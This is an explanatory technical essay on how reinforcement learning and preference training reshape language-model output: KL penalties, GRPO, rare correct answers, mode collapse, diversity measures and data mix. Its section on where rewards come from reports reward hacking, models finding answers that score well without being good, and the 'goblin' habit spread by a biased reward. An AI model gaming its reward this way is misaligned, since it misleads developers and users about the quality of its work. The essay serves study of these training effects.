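Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the last is right. It earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. At $\beta=0.25$, the multiplier for the right answer is $e^4$, or about 54.6, and its probability becomes 0.546/(0.99 + 0.546) ≈ 0.36.

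| $\beta$ | Common wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.088 | 0.027 |
| 0.25 | 0.586 | 0.059 | 0.355 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.995 |

At $\beta=0.25$ the right answer is 36 times more probable than before, but greedy decoding would still produce the common wrong one. The right answer becomes the most probable only when $\beta$ is below 0.22, where $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 90, the original ratio of the common wrong answer's probability to the right answer's. The two wrong answers keep their ratio of 10 to 1. Answers with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, which come largely from frequencies in the training text.

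DeepSeek reports much smaller values of $\beta$, 0.04 for its mathematics model and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At the optimum, a $\beta$ of 0.001 gives a multiplier of $e^{1000}$, which would make a right answer nearly certain even if its original probability were 1 in $10^{100}$. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so this weak penalty discouraged moving away from the starting model only during the first 400 steps. With settings like these, the optimum hardly depends on how rare the right answer was, though training may not get near that optimum.

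GRPO also doesn't optimise exactly this objective. It divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the rewards from one question to the next. Training can't sum over all possible answers, so it estimates the KL divergence from the answers it has sampled. GRPO puts this estimate directly into the loss, where its gradient leaves out the effect of the parameters on which answers the model writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that this version trained stably in experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but that a version with the correct gradient produced better models. The formula is therefore a guide to the direction of training but can't be relied on to forecast exact probabilities.

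### Reward as evidence

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule in the cipher example, and Korbak and colleagues interpret reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. In the three-answer example, the right answer has a prior of 0.01. Evidence of 54.6 to 1 is too weak to make it the most probable answer, but $\beta=0.1$ gives evidence of 22,026 to 1, which makes it the most probable by a wide margin.

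On this reading, what the developers want is separate from how they get it. For a rule such as never using a swear word, the target is the reference model with every text containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Developers can approximate that target by training the model, or they can leave the model unchanged, discard each answer that breaks the rule and draw again. If only 1% of answers are acceptable, the second method takes 100 draws on average for each acceptable answer, so training is worthwhile when many people will use the model.

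The word "evidence" needs some care here, because the developers choose $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier, even though nobody has learned anything new about the answers. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in training runs, such as average reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

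They also argue that the method works because of the penalty, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without a penalty had produced repetitive, less fluent text in translation, summarisation, storytelling and other tasks, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning did about as well as the penalised version. They made this argument in 2022, before developers began to train models heavily on checkable answers. Some developers now leave out the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, omits it to encourage exploration when training on mathematics. So the argument seems stronger for open-ended writing, where a varied set of good texts is part of the goal, than for problems with a single right answer.

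### Without the penalty

Without a penalty, if one answer has the highest reward, the best model writes it every time. When several answers are right, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't determine how often the model writes each one. If the second and third answers in the example both earn 1 point, a model gets a perfect score whether it always writes the second, always writes the third, or mixes the two in any proportion.

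With a penalty, there is a single best model. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, this model approaches the reference model restricted to right answers. In the example, the second answer would get 0.9 and the third 0.1, keeping their original ratio of 9 to 1. In theory, therefore, a tiny penalty and no penalty have very different optima.

In practice the difference is smaller, since a real network can't match the ideal distribution exactly. It has to balance making fewer errors against keeping a wider range of right answers, and a small $\beta$ gives the range very little weight. If two right answers are equally probable in the reference model, dropping one raises the KL divergence by about log 2, or 0.69 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for this equals about 0.07 points of reward, so dropping the answer is worthwhile if it reduces the error rate by more than about 7 percentage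 points. At $\beta=0.001$, a reduction of about 0.07 percentage points is enough. Dymetman argues that this pushes models towards a few safe answers, which would help explain why many of them lose variety in training.

The direction of the KL divergence affects whether a model is penalized for leaving out acceptable answers. Next-token prediction averages the loss over the training text, so the loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in that text. Reinforcement learning averages over what the model writes, so an acceptable answer that the model has stopped writing adds nothing to the average.

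### Answers too rare to learn from

The formulas assume that training can find the right answer. A policy gradient method learns directly only from answers that the model has actually written, so the original probabilities also determine how quickly it can learn. If a right answer has probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^G$:

| Probability of a right answer | Groups of 16 with at least one | Groups of 64 with at least one |
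|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.64% |

When every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is zero. The average is also zero, so all the advantages are zero and the rewards don't change the parameters. Only the penalty, if there is one, can still change them. A model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would need about 625 groups of 16 answers to produce its first right answer to a question.

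DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers each time it was given a question, and it went through its question set only 1.6 times. It had almost no chance of learning from a success on a question that it initially got right once in 10,000 attempts, so its progress on such questions must have come mostly from training on easier ones. Because all questions share the same parameters, a habit like checking each step can become common on easy problems and then raise the success rate on hard ones until right answers begin to appear. Other developers repeat the same questions much more often. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert writes that this kind of training can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, and that it makes reliable the behaviours that worked only occasionally in the base model. With 16 answers per pass, an answer with a probability of 0.0001 would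 have about an 80% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand passes.

Groups in which every answer is right are just as uninformative. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of $N$ answers contains both right and wrong ones as

$$1-\mu^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

where $\mu$ is the model's success rate on the question. For groups of 16, this is nearly 100% at a success rate of one half, but only 15% at either 1% or 99%. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that all-correct groups become more common as training goes on, so a growing share of the questions contributes nothing.

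One common remedy is to discard uninformative groups. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This makes better use of each update but doesn't help with the hardest questions, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out drop out of training. Partial credit can help with these questions. If a programming problem has ten tests and the model's attempts pass zero, two, two and three of them, their rewards differ even though none of the attempts is right.

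A small set of questions makes the problem worse. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 prompts, and the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suspect that too many groups had identical rewards, though they didn't report how many.

A group can also contain a right answer but miss a rarer one. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, but only 1% use an unusual method that also works. By Plyusov and colleagues' formula, about 92% of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers, and so change the model, without including the unusual method. The figure is 49% for groups of two, because many of them contain only right or only wrong answers, and 8% for groups of 256.

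Reinforcement learning can make a right answer less probable if the model doesn't write it during training. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to a common right answer, 5% to a rare right answer and 35% to a wrong answer. In four attempts, it writes the common right answer three times and the wrong one once. With the same large step as in the multiplication example, the common right answer rises to 77% and the wrong one falls to 19%. The rare right answer falls to 4.2%, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. The model's overall accuracy still rises from 65% to 81%.

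Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them right. The total probability of right answers rose for every group size. But with groups of intermediate size, most of that probability ended up on a small fraction of the right answers. As a remedy, they give less weight to groups in which most answers are already right.

### Where the rewards come from

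Lambert contrasts rewards from programs that check answers with rewards from a model of people's preferences. No program can decide whether an answer to a request like "Explain the concept of opportunity cost" is right, so developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model can then score any number of new answers.

When a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract its final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is 77. A wrong answer is unlikely to earn the reward, but the code checks only the result, so any wording or line of reasoning that ends in 77 scores the same.

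DeepSeek used both kinds of reward for DeepSeek-R1, the model it developed after DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Programs checked answers in mathematics, programming and logic. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the company kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall, because the reward model might otherwise have learned to favor longer answers.

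DeepSeek also rewarded wording directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when training DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read and slightly lowered the model's performance.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and people don't fully agree with one another. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which human judges agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. When a model finds answers that score well without being good, researchers call it reward hacking. DeepSeek observed this in large-scale training with reward models, so it didn't use them for reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it included preference rewards in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that programs that check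 answers work well for mathematics and code but don't extend to open-ended tasks, where using a learned reward leads to reward hacking again.

### How "goblin" became common

A small flaw in a reward can make a rare word common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

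OpenAI traced the habit to a personality setting called "Nerdy", which included an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Responses with this setting made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses. The instruction to be playful explained only part of this difference. OpenAI also compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with either word.

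The formula for the penalised optimum shows how strong such a bias can become. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the mention adds 0.2 points to the reward. At $\beta=0.04$, the multiplier is $e^5$, or about 148, and the best model mentions goblins in 13% of its answers. GRPO can also magnify small differences, because it divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last has an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only right answer in the multiplication example. (OpenAI doesn't give the size of the bonus or name its training algorithm, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

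The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, the only setting where the reward applied. As mentions rose there during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality, which is unsurprising because the same parameters produce both. The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which models' answers become training text for later models. Next-token prediction on that text then reinforces a pattern that a reward made frequent.

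This is good evidence that the reward caused much of the increase, because OpenAI could compare scores for the same tasks and follow the habit through training. But the company doesn't report a comparison between runs that differed only in this reward, so the size of its effect is uncertain. Researchers are starting to develop general methods for such questions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

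OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding tool.

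## Why preference training makes answers more alike

A reward can make a model repeat itself even without a quirk like the one behind "goblin". A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one every time, about a coffee that goes to the police because it got mugged. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few answers where many would be acceptable. Base models vary their answers more, so researchers look for the cause in post-training.

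### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is the number of different answers in a fixed number of attempts. Entropy also takes the probabilities into account, and its exponential gives an effective number of answers, as in the cat example. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

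$$C=\sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

Its inverse, $1/C$, is another effective number of answers. Suppose one model tells five jokes equally often, while a second tells one of them 92% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time:

| Measure | Even model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Different jokes in 16 attempts, on average | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Effective number from entropy | 5 | 1.5 |
| Effective number from collisions | 5 | 1.2 |

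The rare jokes still turn up now and then, which adds to the count of different jokes but hardly affects the collision probability.

Long answers are almost never identical, so researchers measure how similar they are. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the average distance between pairs of vectors shows how much the answers differ in meaning. The Vendi score converts the similarities between these vectors into an effective number of distinct answers. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all alike to 16 if they have nothing in common. Measures of wording can give a different result because a model can express the same idea in many ways.

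### Small majorities become large ones

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A model that reflected their views would write A 60% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that standard preference training pushes the model toward writing A far more often than that.

The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers A with probability $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. To fit the 60/40 split, the difference between the rewards has to be

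$$r_A-r_B=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.405$$

The best model under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the ratio between the two answers becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, or 57.7. If the reference model wrote both answers equally often, the trained model writes A in 57.7/58.7, or about 98%, of cases. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

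Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With an even reference model, the optimal share of A is:

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An exact tie in preference leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged, but even a slight preference can matter if $\beta$ is small. This could explain why a model settles on one of two synonyms that people like almost equally. The base model's frequencies also matter. If it wrote B 58 times as often as A, a 60% majority for A would only make the two equally common.

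Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes desirable. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this is probably random error. If each rater picks the correct answer 60% of the time, a model that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. But on a question like how best to reduce income inequality, a 60/40 split reflects real disagreement, and the same training nearly erases the minority view. The reward model is trained on the same split in both cases, so its scores can't distinguish error from disagreement.

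### Raters prefer familiar text

Majority preferences can favour a rare answer over a common one. Zhang and colleagues describe a bias that always favours common ones. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward typical text for this reason, the reward has an extra term:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual quality, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the penalised optimum gives

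$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their base probabilities to the power $\gamma$. For example, suppose the base model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3, and the probabilities become proportional to $0.6^3=0.216$ and $0.4^3=0.064$, or about 77% and 23%. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model.

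To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using another base model, GLM 4.5. The odds of this happening by chance are negligible. But helpfulness also depends on qualities such as clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the estimated bias could be a preference for better answers.

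The estimate also doesn't show how strong the sharpening is, because *Verbalized Sampling* measured log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer. For two 200-token answers, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.57/200, so at $\beta=0.1$ the power is only 1.03. Even that can matter for long texts. If one answer's log-probability is 50 nats higher than the other's, the extra 0.03 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about four.

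### Possible but almost never written

Mode collapse can still happen with a KL penalty, though a common objection is that the penalty prevents it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the penalised optimum gives every answer a probability above zero, and concludes that a model trained this way can't collapse. But an answer with a probability above zero can still be so unlikely that it practically never appears. At $\beta=0.01$, a 60/40 preference leaves the minority answer with a probability of about 1 in $4\times10^{17}$.

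GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make a narrow distribution the goal of training, so even perfect optimisation wouldn't make answers more varied. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak, small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. Answers that earn equal rewards keep their proportions from the reference model at the optimum, however uneven those are.

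They also find that the direction of the KL divergence matters less than the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. Other researchers see more promise in changing the divergence. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this choice a neglected key to preserving variety.

Training without a penalty adds another pressure towards collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised model that adjusts a separate score for each answer, with no sampling luck. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

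$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_i a_i-\pi_j a_j$$

where $a$ is an answer's reward minus the average reward. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and a wrong one has 0.4. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.4, but the common one gets a push of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the rare one only 0.04. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the ratio between the right ones has grown from 5 to 1 to about 33 to 1. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but with equal rewards it slows down a great deal, because the advantages shrink towards zero as wrong answers disappear.

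A network's limits can make its answers even more alike. In an experiment by Dymetman, a tiny model wrote strings of three symbols from a set of three, and a string counted as correct if its first and last symbols matched. The model's only input was the previous symbol, so it couldn't use the first symbol when choosing the last. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous symbol. The other six correct strings should have had about half the probability. At $\beta=0.1$ it wrote 000 alone 97% of the time. The same model kept more variety when trained to cover all the correct strings, but only 39% of its output was correct.

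### Variety at each stage of training

These arguments concern preference training and reinforcement learning, but a model may lose much of its variety earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published copies after every stage. All the models tested had 7 billion parameters and came from the same base model, but their training followed three lines:

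- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.
- Instruct went through the same stages, but its supervised examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from mathematics to stories. The table gives the average change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

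| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training caused a large loss of variety only in the Instruct line. Think had lost most of its variety before DPO began, so DPO had little left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that earlier loss to Think's narrow set of training examples. Next-token prediction teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training text, so a model trained on text written by two similar models will write like them.

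The evidence on data is only suggestive, because the researchers compared published models and didn't vary the training examples. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning also started from the Think model, which had already lost variety. This fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, which could be due to the broader data or to further training.

RL-Zero's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet on average the models lost little variety. The collapse that Sinha and colleagues derive may therefore progress little in a training run of ordinary length. However, many of the 15 tasks were unlike the tasks rewarded in training, and the models were also less accurate than Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 50 to 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

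The Think and Instruct models' answers became more alike in meaning rather than in wording. On story prompts, the measured variety of Think's wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Having Think answer without writing out its reasoning didn't restore the variety in meaning.

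Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a base model gives six different wrong answers to a sum and the trained model always gives the right one, the loss of variety is harmless. To separate this effect, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only. If, for example, variety fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the loss would be real narrowing and the rest would be the removal of errors.

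| Task | Narrowing among correct answers | Removal of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 17% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% | over 90% |

The narrowing can reduce the benefit of voting, a way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both about 49% accurate on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. (Less variety can also reduce the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.) On TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the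 misconception.

The same calculation isn't possible for stories or opinions, because no program can decide which of them are errors. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, Think's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's, but the measure can't show which views disappeared.

### Models can also be too varied

Low variety is a fault only if the target is more varied. Skobelev and colleagues divide a model's collision probability by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

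They had four small chat models answer questions from three large opinion surveys, each time as a member of a given demographic group. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 real people's answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller amounts of data could do harm, though. On one survey, the ratio of the model that had started close to 1 first rose to 2.2.

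On programming problems, before fine-tuning, two of the four models wrote less varied programs than human programmers did, and two wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. Some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes, since the human programs had all passed a check, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. In a separate experiment, small models trained from scratch on an artificial language were too varied with very little training data and mostly not varied enough with more.

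A bound in the paper explains why more data helps:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model's. If next-token training brings the KL divergence down to 0.01 nats, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. So supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently reduce variety if its examples are as varied as the target. This is compatible with the explanations based on majorities, typicality or weak penalties, in which the training objective itself favours a narrow distribution and more data would only bring the model closer to it.

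### Losing the ability to take another view

A model that usually gives one kind of answer can still be useful to people who want another if it changes its answer when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether one-sided training damages this ability in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to always favour the same side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts individual choice first and one that puts the group first.

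With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of the training. As training went on, they became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side. DPO and reinforcement learning from a reward model produced the same pattern, and a weaker KL penalty made it stronger. The models lost this ability later when they answered in their own words, so some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

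The models might have been able to identify the other side's answer but not given it, or they might have been unable to tell which answer it was. To find out, Dierking and colleagues described a point of view and asked the models which of the two answers expressed it. The models also failed this test on most questions where the instruction had failed. The researchers then trained the worst-affected Llama models only to match answers to points of view. Success at both matching answers and taking the requested side rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained preference when the prompt didn't request a particular view.

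The two kinds of prompt were worded similarly, so part of this recovery may come from practice on a closely related task. The training was also deliberately more extreme than that of commercial models, which learn from many values at once. But the experiment shows that measuring only a model's usual answers can miss a loss that matters to its users.

### What the remedies achieve

Raising the temperature can make answers more varied, but it changes one token at a time and soon produces nonsense. Slocum and colleagues instead change the training objective. A KL penalty rewards both varied output and output that is likely under the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the reward for variety its own weight, $\alpha$ (unrelated to the typicality bias), and keeps $\beta$ for the reward for staying close to the reference model. If the reference model gives the answers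 equal probability, training then raises a preference split to the power $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\beta$. The 60/40 split becomes 88/12 at $\alpha=0.2$ and stays at 60/40 at $\alpha=1$.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with 128 attempts at each of the hardest GSM8K problems, the method beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because concentrating on the most likely answer works well when that answer is usually right.

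Verbalized sampling needs no training. The user asks for several answers together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee, each with a number. *Verbalized Sampling* compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. Averaged over a range of models, semantic variety on a scale from 0 to 100 was:

| Task | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
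|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Much of the gain, especially for jokes, comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that also asking for probabilities made little difference or made results worse on simple questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for all of them, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Both prompts still show that a model can produce many answers that it rarely gives when asked for one.

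Other remedies change the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and more variety after small adjustments to the size of the rewards, both in language models and in models that design molecules. The formula for the penalised optimum shows why small adjustments can be enough. If one good answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference model, an extra reward of $\beta\log 9$ for the rarer one, or 0.022 points at $\beta=0.01$, makes them equally likely.

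Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the answer's share of its group. If 12 of 16 attempts give one right answer and 4 give another, each attempt earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 points in the first case and 1/0.25 = 4 in the second. They tested this on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions and counted how many of them the trained models found:

| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | With scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
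| Networks of cause and effect | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures seen from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules for genetic data | 10% | 61% |

The method needs groups large enough to estimate how common each answer is. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, groups of four raised the share of solutions found to only 18%. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy for diagrams but much harder for stories.

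## How the mix of training text decides what reinforcement learning amplifies

Giving rare solutions a larger reward helps only if the model already writes them occasionally, and which solutions it writes depends on its earlier training text. To find out how much that text matters, researchers train models on different text, apply the same reinforcement learning to each and compare the results.

### A few worked solutions among many bare answers

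*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a case simple enough to calculate. The task is to find the parity of $d$ bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Short training examples give only the bits and the answer, while long ones give the bits and then the parity so far after each bit. For the bits 1 0 1 1 0, the short example continues with "1" and the long one with "1 1 0 1 1", where the last digit is the answer. The share of long examples is $p$.

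The long examples are easy to learn, because each new digit depends only on the digit before it and one more bit. In the short examples, the model must compute the answer from all the bits in a single step. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so a rule that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing, and training has no partly successful rule to build on. Researchers believe neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn this. With 50 bits, there are about $10^{15}$ possible inputs.

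A model that can work out the answer only in a long solution still writes some short answers, because the loss favours matching the frequencies in the text. It writes a long solution, which is right, with probability $p$, and otherwise a short answer, which is right half the time. Its accuracy at temperature 1 is therefore $(1+p)/2$, or 62.5% if a quarter of the examples are long.

Greedy decoding does worse. The first digit of a long solution always copies the first bit, while a short answer matches the first bit half the time. With $p=0.25$, the model gives that digit a probability of 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, so greedy decoding writes it. Short answers account for 0.375 of the 0.625 and long solutions for only 0.25, so greedy decoding then stops. Its answer is a copy of the first bit, which is the right parity half the time. Greedy decoding writes the long solution only if $p>(1-p)/2$, that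 is, if more than a third of the examples are long.

Reinforcement learning changes these shares. In STaR, one of the simplest methods, the model answers many questions, the training code discards the wrong answers, and the model then trains on the rest with next-token prediction. All the long solutions survive, but only half of the short answers do. The share of long solutions becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

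which doubles the odds of a long solution in every round. If one example in 100 is long, training goes like this:

| Rounds of STaR | Long solutions | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 50% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 50% |
| 6 | 39% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 100% |

Between round 0 and round 10 of this calculation, the model learns nothing new about parity. It could already produce the long solution, and the rewards made that solution common enough for greedy decoding to select it. Its answers also get longer, although length itself earns no reward. This is one possible explanation for why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training.

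The number of rounds grows very slowly as long solutions become rarer. When one solution in a million is long, 19 rounds are enough. But the model also needs enough long solutions in pretraining to learn them, and it must write enough of them in each round to train on. The number of pretraining examples and the number of samples per round that this takes both grow with $1/p$. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that training is efficient only if $p$ isn't exponentially small in $d$. With $d = 50$ bits, $p = 1/d^2$ means one long example in 2,500, which is manageable. But $p = 1/2^d$ means one in about $10^{15}$, so the model would practically never see one. The proof covers a chain of simple linear models, with a reward that checks every step of the solution.

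Transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. With 50 bits and long answers in a quarter of the examples, greedy decoding was still no more accurate than chance after nearly 13 million training examples. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%, with GRPO and with two other algorithms, while the answers grew from one digit to 50. If reinforcement learning began too early in pretraining, the answers could get longer without becoming correct. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token prediction eventually succeeded without reinforcement learning.

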